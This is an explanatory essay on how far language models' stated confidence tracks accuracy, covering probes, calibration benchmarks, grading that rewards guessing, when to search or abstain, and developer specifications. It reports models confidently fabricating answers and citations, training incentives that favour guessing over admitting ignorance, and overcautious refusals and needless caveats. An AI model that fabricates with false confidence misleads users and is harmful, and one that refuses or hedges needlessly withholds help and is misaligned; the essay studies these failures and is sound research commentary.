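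Jonathan Schaffer imagines a demon that leaves people with true beliefs and good reasons for them, but makes them base those beliefs on bad reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the debasing demon. A system that always cited supporting pages but never relied on them would be similar, and a user couldn't discover this by reading the pages. The user might find out only when a page changed. If the IEEE corrected its list of winners, a system that relied on the list would give the new name, while one that relied on memory could keep giving the old name and link to another page that still had it.

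## What a model's confidence says about whether it is right

When a model answers from memory, its stated confidence may be the user's only guide to how far to trust the answer. An answer such as "Michio Sugeno. I am 90% sure" can mislead in two ways. The model may have no internal information about whether its answer is right, or it may have that information but state a number that doesn't reflect it. The evidence so far points mostly to the second problem. Models have fairly good internal information about which questions they can answer, but the percentages they state only partly reflect it.

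### Signals inside the model

The simplest internal confidence signal is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. Before writing each token, the model scores every candidate and converts the scores into probabilities, which are often too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant before converting them. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the best constant was 4.1. If there were only two possible answers and one scored 4.1 points higher, its probability would fall from about 98% to 73%. After the correction, GPT-4o's expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions was under 5 percentage points.

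Free-form answers are harder to score this way, because "Michio Sugeno", "Professor Sugeno" and "It was Sugeno" compete for probability although they name the same man. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, deals with this by asking the question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

If all ten answers name Sugeno, *H* is 0. If six name Sugeno and four name Schmidhuber, it is 0.67, and if all ten names differ, it is 2.30. The method takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering once. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also warns that repeated agreement isn't independent evidence, since every answer comes from the same parameters.

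A probe reads the model's activations directly. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained probes on two models that reason in writing before they answer. Each probe read the activations between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer, and learned from 10,000 trivia questions to predict whether the answer would be right. The researchers then compared it with the confidence the model stated. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B:

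| Question set | Correct | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

A program that always reported 7% would also be calibrated in the last row, so that result is less impressive than it looks. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of the set that contains the Rosenblatt question, the probe for the other model had an AUROC of only 0.63. This is better than the 0.53 for the model's stated confidence, but it is a weak signal for obscure facts.

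The probes were also better at identifying which questions a model could answer than which of its answers were right. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probes ranked a right one above a wrong one only about 65% of the time. If a model named Sugeno six times and Schmidhuber four, a probe would be little help in choosing between them.

### Features that mark a familiar name

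An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), suggests where part of this signal comes from. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that each respond to a particular kind of input. They asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

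Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-entity features responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The same features distinguished known from unknown entities for all four kinds of entity.

The researchers then steered the model by changing these features while it ran. Boosting the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly every question about unknown entities, and also one about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-entity feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it normally declined to answer questions about. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. These features therefore help cause refusals, though the effects were weaker in two larger models.

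Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the version of Gemma that had not been trained as an assistant. Training Gemma to decline questions seems to have used a distinction already present in the model.

But a name can be familiar to a model that lacks the fact in question. For example, a model may have been trained on a lot of text about Frank Rosenblatt and the IEEE without storing who won the award in 2010. A known-entity feature could then push it towards answering when it should decline, which may be part of why DeepSeek's model named Schmidhuber.

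### Checking a claim without looking anything up

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, compared several kinds of signal on one task. A model has to judge a single claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", from its parameters alone. The claim can come from a person, another model or a template. The researchers tested 18 methods on nine sets of claims with three small open models. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the methods.

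| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the claim's wording | 0.69 |
| Asking the model for a score | 0.72 |
| INTRA, a classifier that reads the middle layers | 0.73 |
| Asking the model for a score, with five search results | 0.78 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, a much larger model, with no search | 0.84 |

Reading the model's activations beat asking it for a score by only one point on average. In this test the model saw ten examples and reasoned before it gave a score, so a carefully prompted score can recover most of what the best classifier found. Using a larger model made far more difference than reading a small model's activations. The probability the model assigned to a claim's wording was a poor guide for claims about the rarest entities, so it is less useful for checking a claim about an obscure award.

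### Whether models act on their confidence

A signal that researchers can extract from a model might not affect what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether it does in four phases, using their multiple-choice version of SimpleQA.

In the first phase, models had to choose one of four answers to each of 1,000 questions. The researchers recorded the corrected probability of the chosen answer. They also showed each model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

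The second phase added a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o was told that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first phase was a much better predictor of abstaining than the question's difficulty, its topic, or the amount of relevant text in Wikipedia. Ten extra points of confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely, and at a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

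Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy only to 69.1% on the questions it answered. If its choices stayed the same between the phases, it declined about 63% of the questions it had got wrong and 53% of those it had got right. A strict cut-off based on its probabilities should have done much better, since their AUROC was 0.90 on the questions the researchers used for the correction.

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose activations they could change. They averaged its activations over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and over 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, then steered along the difference between the two averages. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Pushing its activations towards low confidence raised this to as much as 66.5%, and pushing them towards high confidence lowered it to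 7.0%.

This shows that the direction controls abstention, but less clearly that it represents Gemma's estimate of whether it is right. The researchers had sorted the questions by how much more probable the best answer was than abstaining. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so any change that moved probability away from abstaining would make it abstain less.

In the last phase, the models were told to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. Higher thresholds produced more abstentions, but the models didn't follow the instruction literally. With the threshold at 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80%. A user who asks for an answer "only if you are more than 90% sure" will make the model more cautious, but can't assume that it is more than 90% confident in every answer it gives.

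In all four models, stated confidence (such as "I am 90% sure") separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the output probabilities did. But it improved predictions of when a model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the output probabilities. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.3–0.4), and Gemma's activations just before the answer contained information about both. Xi and colleagues cite a later finding by Kumaran that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

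### How accurate the stated numbers are

Some recent models are quite good at stating their confidence. ConfidenceBench has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter are about physical situations, a quarter are precise calculations, and a quarter ask for single words from well-known books. The rest are about things nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right. The table shows five of the models and one human volunteer.

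| | Correct | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than a program that guesses at random and always reports 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, scored by far the worst. Nearly all its probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little to do with whether it was right. The human score comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question, so it shows that the best models are in a reasonable range, but not that they match people in general.

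Only the questions about books test recall of specific facts, so a good overall score is weak evidence about obscure prizes. Kale (2026) tested factual recall separately in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*. He asked models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, had them answer it, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right.

| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
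|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Answering first helped a little on factual questions and much more on mathematics, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79. This makes sense because working through a problem can show how hard it is, while producing a name reveals little about whether the name is right. Probes on the five open models again did better than the models' stated confidence, with a calibration error about 0.17 lower and an AUROC 0.10 higher on factual questions after answering.

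GPT-5.4's AUROC of 0.61 is only slightly better than chance. The calibration errors may be larger than they would be on everyday questions, because Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total. For a model that gets most questions right, this means dropping some right answers, which makes the model look more overconfident than it is. This selection shouldn't affect the AUROC much.

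### What else moves the number

A model's confidence depends partly on how famous the subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models typically rated their confidence at 5 for famous entities and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure entities, confidence did not vary with fame. It did vary with whether the model had known the particular fact, but this explained only about 2% of the variation. Across all the questions, GPT-4o's confidence correlated at 0.31 with fame and 0.21 with knowing the fact. For Claude, both correlations were about 0.39.

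A subject's fame is a fair guide to whether a model's claim about it is right, because models recall more about famous subjects. It fails for obscure facts about famous subjects, such as the 2010 winner of an award named after a well-known researcher.

The meaning of a confidence score also depends on the model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify an answer by its author's age. Three of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, were more confident when they were wrong, while Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right. Guessing ages is a different task from recalling facts, but the results show how much typical scores can vary between models. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88.0 with a standard deviation of 5.2, so 90 was a typical score for it. Claude Fable 5's averaged 67.7 with a standard deviation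 of 7.0, so 90 would have been more than three standard deviations above its average.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* kept a model's trivia answer fixed and asked for its confidence in that answer with several equivalent wordings. The stated confidence varied enough to change decisions that depended on a cut-off. An application that shows only answers above 85% might show "Michio Sugeno" with one wording and hide it with another.

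A model's confidence levels can also contradict one another. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) asked a model separately about its own answer and about alternatives to it. The confidence levels often added up to more than 100%, and the total tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong. A user can try the same check by asking in separate conversations how likely it is that Sugeno won the award and how likely it is that Schmidhuber did. If the model answers 90% and 70%, at least one is too high, because only one person won.

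### Why the number doesn't follow the signal

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a Qwen model, one direction closely tracked how often the model got a question right (a correlation of 0.80), and another tracked the confidence it stated. The cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so they were about as unrelated as directions picked at random. The model's activations contained information about its accuracy, but the part that determined its stated confidence depended little on that information.

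The mismatch got worse when the prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. The researchers compared the direction in the model's activations that separates high from low confidence with the direction that separates high from low accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.26. When it had to do both, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, which means the directions were largely opposite.

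Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but they measured it before the model had written any reasoning. Their prompt asked for the confidence first and the solution second, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, so the effect came from being asked to do both tasks. Other results suggest that reasoning itself can help. Kale's models usually did better after answering, and GPT-5's Brier score on ConfidenceBench improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 and 0.121 at the two higher settings.

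Training explains more of the problem. Developers often reward a reasoning model only for right answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer and the stated confidence earns nothing. Some researchers have added a reward for honest confidence. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is

*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)².

A wrong answer at 95% confidence costs about 0.90, while a wrong answer at 10% costs only 0.01. This should teach a model to use low numbers when it is unsure. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why it often doesn't. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model actually produces. If the model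 states the value *c*ᵢ with probability *π*ᵢ, the strength of the training signal for that value is

*π*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *J*),

where *u*ᵢ is the expected reward for stating *c*ᵢ and *J* is the average reward. A number that the model uses once in a thousand responses gets almost no reinforcement, even if it would be the best one to state.

When Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with this reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't improve. The model had shifted between a few high confidence scores without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on one mathematics test than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. They improved both calibration and discrimination, mostly on reasoning problems, by first training the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence.

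Xi and colleagues trained a model to state the confidence that a probe estimated from hidden states. They collected a model's reasoning and answers, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and trained a model of the same family on the result. In one example, the model was asked for the first British European City of Culture and answered "York" with 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow, and the probe's estimate was 66%. After this training, Qwen3-14B's average calibration error on the three sets of questions it hadn't trained on fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Users can read the improved confidence estimate in the reply, without access to the activations.

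### When confidence is highest for inventions

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports the most worrying result. When small models from four open families were asked how confident they were in their answers, their AUROCs were 0.28–0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. If this held generally, a model saying it was 90% sure that Sugeno won would be a reason to doubt that he did.

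One of the families was Llama-3.1, and Kale measured an AUROC of 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, so the models' small size alone doesn't explain the inversion. The questions are a more likely cause. Kale's all had real answers, while Mason and Anand compared ordinary facts, such as the boiling point of water, with inventions, such as a plausible syndrome with a made-up name. Confidence was moderate for the facts and highest for the plausible inventions. The models may have accepted what the question presupposed, much as models give high confidence to several competing answers when they don't know the right one.

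Clear instructions and stronger models may also help. Most models on ConfidenceBench gave about 25% confidence on the questions nobody could answer, but the prompt had defined 25% as a random guess among four options. The inversion is a good reason to ignore a small model's confidence about something that may not exist. The Rosenblatt Award does exist, so Kale's results are the better guide to the 90%.

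Mason and Anand got better results from token probabilities. They gave four models 100 answerable questions and 100 that had no answer. Entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next tokens, separated good responses from fabrications with an AUROC of 0.76. If a person could check only 10% of the responses, choosing them by entropy would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 81.7%. Choosing them by length would raise it to 79.2%, because fabrications tended to be longer.

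Entropy failed to detect fabricated references, because the models wrote fabricated citations with lower entropy than real ones. Low entropy is therefore no reason to trust a citation such as "according to the IEEE's 2010 awards booklet". Chen and colleagues trained probes that could detect wrong titles and authors, so a model's activations may still contain information about errors that its token probabilities lack.

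Mason and Anand also offer a proof that the problem is unavoidable for a model that sees only the question. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model should give its conclusion with probability at least 1 − *ε*. If it doesn't exist, the model should abstain with probability at least 1 − *ε*. A model that behaves the same way in both cases can't meet both requirements when *ε* is below 0.5, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

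The proof assumes that the model is the same whether or not the study exists. But if the study exists and enough people wrote about it, training would have given the model different parameters. The proof therefore applies only to facts that left no usable trace in training. A closed-book model can't know those facts, but it can still avoid fabrication by abstaining.

### How readers take expressions of certainty

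A good signal is useful only if readers interpret it correctly. In Kumaran and colleagues' scale, "Very good chance" meant 70–80% and "Highly likely" meant 80–90%, but a reader who sees only the words may take them to mean quite different percentages. Stating a percentage avoids that problem, though the reader still has to work out which group of answers it is accurate for.

The wording and length of a model's explanation also affect how much readers trust its answer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated how often a model was right when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model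 writes "I am 60% sure" and then gives three paragraphs of confident explanation, readers may still overestimate the chance that it is right.

### When "90% sure" is evidence

The model's 90% confidence is evidence that Sugeno won if the model gives that figure more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose the model gets 70% of similar questions right. If it attaches 90% confidence to 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, then by Bayes' theorem the figure raises the probability that Sugeno won from 70% to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12), or about 82%. If it attaches 90% confidence to 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, the probability rises only to about 71%. If it behaves like Mason and Anand's models and attaches 90% confidence to 50% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, the probability falls to about 59%.

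To know which case applies, a user needs a record of how well that model's stated confidence has matched its accuracy on similar questions, when asked for in similar words. Without one, the user should start from the model's success rate on obscure facts and adjust it only slightly for the 90%. A low number may be more informative. Many models rarely state confidence below 50%, so if one replies "Michio Sugeno. I am 40% sure", the user has good reason to look the answer up.

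### Whether the model has access to its grounds

A model's internal signals give it some of the awareness of its grounds that access internalists require. BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, has no indication of whether his belief about the President is likely to be true, while a model has some indication of whether it can answer a question and can decline to answer on that basis. Some reliabilists think Norman's belief is unjustified because he lacks roughly this kind of monitor. Models have one, but it works poorly on obscure facts.

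But the signal indicates how likely the model is to be right, not what its reasons are. It doesn't indicate, for example, that the IEEE's booklet lists Sugeno. A strict access internalist would say that the model still lacks access to its grounds. A more lenient one might reply that people who remember when Lincoln was born usually have only a feeling of remembering, and that this feeling is enough to justify their belief.

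Even on the lenient view, the believer must have access to the feeling. A model's activations can contain a good estimate of its accuracy while its stated confidence barely reflects that estimate. Training like Xi and colleagues' narrows that gap. Without such training, a researcher can often judge whether the model knows who won the award more accurately by probing its activations than by relying on its own report.

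## When a model should assert, hedge, abstain or look it up

A model asked about the Rosenblatt Award can name Sugeno flatly, name him with a hedge, decline to answer, or search before it replies. A flat answer can mislead the user, but a refusal can withhold a correct name.

### How much support a flat statement needs

Philosophers call a rule about when you may state something a norm of assertion. On Timothy Williamson's view, the best-known one, you should assert something only if you know it. His standard case is a lottery in which the draw has taken place but nobody has announced the result. You tell a friend who holds one of a million tickets, "Your ticket didn't win." That is almost certainly true, but your friend could fairly complain on finding out that you had no inside information. Williamson's explanation is that you didn't know the ticket had lost. The rule also explains why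 "Sugeno won, but I don't know whether he did" sounds odd, even though both halves could be true.

If models can't know anything, Williamson's rule forbids them to state anything flatly, even that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. That is hard to accept as practical advice. A reliabilist who thinks models can know things would allow a flat answer when the model's recall is reliable enough. But the lottery case suggests that a model with only a high probability to go on should say "probably Michio Sugeno".

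Jennifer Lackey's weaker rule requires only that it be reasonable for you to believe what you assert, and that you assert it partly for that reason. Her example is Stella, a creationist teacher who seems to do nothing wrong by teaching evolution even though she doesn't believe in it. This rule suits language models better because it depends on what the evidence supports and doesn't require the speaker to hold the belief. It still rules out asserting a name the model made up, even if the name happens to be right.

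The two rules also disagree about well-supported mistakes. Someone who read "Michael Sugeno" in a respected journal and repeated the mistake has broken Williamson's rule, though with a good excuse, but has done nothing wrong on Lackey's view. The difference matters little to a developer, who can only train a model to respond to the support it has.

Both rules apply to exactly what a sentence states. "It was probably Sugeno" needs support only for the probability. "Michio Sugeno, according to the IEEE's 2010 awards booklet" contains two claims, and a model might have enough support for the name but not for the booklet. It should then give the name alone, or suggest checking the IEEE's records.

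### Why tests reward guessing

Pretraining leaves models prone to making up answers about rarely mentioned facts, though later training could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model assigns a 20% chance to Schmidhuber having won, naming him earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model gets its best expected score by never abstaining.

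On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Developers use accuracy scores like these to choose training data and methods, and to decide which model to release, so a model that guesses when unsure has an advantage even if nobody wants it to guess.

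In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks treat uncertainty. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its marking scheme could still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer containing made-up facts. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't change much as long as the main tests reward guessing.

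Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search will not bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no answer anyone can find, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. If a search fails, the model must still choose between guessing and abstaining, and it has the same incentive to guess as it would without search.

This account of the incentive is convincing, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the incentive causes. Developers can also resist the incentive. Google's Gemini 4 models, which have a 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, usually decline questions they can't answer correctly.

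### Stating what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how it will be graded. The instructions give a confidence target *t*, and say that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

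This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only if the model's confidence exceeds the target.

With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure of Sugeno should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 70% it should abstain, because answering would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds. The 2026 version gives 3.)

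Some human exams have long worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Students know the penalty, so they can decide when to guess. Some earlier tests of language models also penalized errors, but their makers mostly left the penalties out of the instructions.

Changing the penalty can reverse a ranking. The table applies four penalties to Claude Fable 5.2's AA-Omniscience results (79% right and 12% wrong) and to the results assumed earlier for Gemini 4 Carbon (60% right and about 1.6% wrong).

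| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Fable 5.2, per 100 questions | Carbon, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 79 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 75% | 3 | 43 | 55 |
| 90% | 9 | −29 | 46 |

Neither model was told about these penalties, so the table may be unfair to Fable 5.2, which could have abstained more often if told that errors were heavily penalized. The argument for stating the target is that, without one, which model comes out best depends on a penalty the models have to guess.

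Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. Stating a penalty of 1 point raised every model's score, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question. The models also abstained more as the target rose. But with targets of 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. At the 75% target, this means that each model was right less than 75% of the time when it answered. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested didn't follow a stated threshold literally either.

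The researchers then added a simple check. The model answered each question twice and compared its two answers, and it abstained if they disagreed. These are the results without any stated penalty, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
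| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two-thirds, but all four models would have scored lower with it on a leaderboard based on accuracy. When the instructions stated the penalty for wrong answers, the check improved every model's score at every penalty level. It helped even when there was no penalty, because the model then picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

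Test makers seem to have only partly adopted the 2025 paper's proposal so far. The net score on AA-Omniscience, released two months after the paper, amounts to a 50% confidence target, but the test's instructions don't state the penalty for wrong answers. In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular tests still marked answers only as right or wrong.

They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target, which weakens their remedy. A model that abstains well when the prompt states the penalty for an error may still misjudge how much harm an error would do in an ordinary conversation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but inventing a lift's weight limit could be dangerous, especially if the invented limit is too high.

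Kalai and colleagues' scoring also has no category for hedged answers, only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. At any confidence target below 99.9999%, a model could score well by flatly telling the lottery player that the ticket had lost, which is the statement Williamson's case is meant to rule out. "Your ticket almost certainly lost" would be just as useful and wouldn't suggest that the model had inside information. Kalai and colleagues would like tests to handle such wording.

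### When a search is worth its cost

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. None of them searched the web, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT first noted that the letters could stand for different things, then gave an invented phrase as one of the most common meanings. The hedge was accurate but didn't warn the user that the phrase was invented. Searching, or asking where the user had seen the letters, would have been more useful.

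Searching takes time and computing power, so it isn't always worthwhile. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is right 87% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after a search. A wrong answer loses 20 points compared with a right one, and each search loses 1 point. Searching prevents an error 8% of the time, which saves 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 points on average. That is more than the 1 point lost by searching, so the model should search. If an error lost fewer than 12.5 points, the model should answer from memory.

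To include abstaining, we have to split the 20 points between the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one. Suppose a right answer is worth 5 points more than no answer, and a wrong one 15 points less. The confidence target is then 15/20, or 75%. The table shows the average result of each choice, after deducting points for searching.

| Chance of being right from memory | Answer from memory | Search first | Abstain |
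|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.8 | 4.0 at most | 0 |
| 87% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 60% | −3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

A model that is 99% sure of the capital of Mongolia should answer from memory, because even a perfect search could add only 0.2 points. If searching makes a model right 95% of the time, it should search whenever its confidence from memory is below 90%. It should abstain only if it can't search and is less than 75% sure, or if it is still less than 75% sure after searching.

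The 87% in the first calculation is an average, and a model that relied on averages to decide when to search would search for every fact or for none. It needs a separate confidence for each question, but for obscure facts, a model's confidence is often a poor guide to which answers are right. A developer could allow for this by having the model search for any fact that few documents are likely to mention or that may have changed since training, however confident the model seems. The model would then search on the Rosenblatt question, because its answer is probably in few documents.

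Searching also gives the user a page to check, a benefit the figures don't measure. For a journalist who has to show an editor where a name came from, that page may matter more than the eight extra points of accuracy.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI (2025) publishes rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version, models answering medical, legal and financial questions should give information and a concise disclaimer, but not the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. For example, if a user gets dizzy on standing up, a reply that gives only a diagnosis, orthostatic hypotension, breaks the rule. An acceptable reply explains that dizziness has many possible causes, describes the typical one, and lists signs that the user should see a doctor.

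A reply can also break the rule by being too cautious. When a user asks whether to buy shares in a company, disclaiming expertise and listing general factors to consider isn't enough. The acceptable reply still declines to give direct advice, but it points out that index funds suit most people better than individual shares and offers to look up analysts' reports.

Another example, on average SAT scores by ethnicity and parents' education, is mainly about fairness, but it also shows how the company expects a model to handle statistics. In the acceptable reply, the model searches the web, gives the figures and cites the College Board's annual report. A model should clearly look up statistics that change every year.

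Kalai and colleagues describe OpenAI's general guidance on uncertainty as a vague ranking, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, also ranked hedged answers. Its order, from best to worst, was: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This is sensible, but a ranking isn't enough to decide whether a model that is 60% sure should answer. That depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which a confidence target specifies.

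According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first change addresses a weakness that Mason and Anand demonstrated with invented syndromes.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty, acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious model. The calibration standard applies to hedges as well as flat statements, because a model that is 99% sure but writes "I think it may be Ulaanbaatar" conveys too little confidence.

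These documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Model Spec is partly a target and that its models don't yet follow it perfectly. That same month, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests to measure how closely models follow it.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, ask for considerably more. They are researchers at Google, and their subject is AI systems that gather and spread knowledge without constant human direction. Such systems, they argue, deserve trust only if they meet three conditions:

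- **Competence:** experts have tested the system in the relevant field. It can tell established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and recognises when its information may be out of date.
- **Falsifiability:** on request, it can show what evidence a claim rests on and state the conditions under which the claim would no longer hold.
- **Epistemic virtue:** it avoids false statements, is honest about the limits of its knowledge, and revises its claims when the evidence changes.

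A bare claim from memory doesn't easily meet the second condition, because the model usually can't trace the name "Michio Sugeno" to a document. The model could still meet part of the condition by replying, "Michio Sugeno. I'm answering from memory, and the IEEE's list of recipients would settle it." That tells the user where the name came from and what would prove it wrong. Marchal and colleagues want a faithful account of how a system reached its conclusion, and they accept that current methods can't reliably provide one. Their paper is a proposal, so it has no results showing that users would judge more accurately when to trust systems built this way.

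### What caution costs

Abstaining withholds true answers as well as false ones. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, checking for consistency reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions by about 820 and its right answers by about 430. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. It would not be worthwhile for someone brainstorming quiz questions who intends to check every name anyway. Claude Opus 4.8's frequent refusals to supply references involve the same trade-off.

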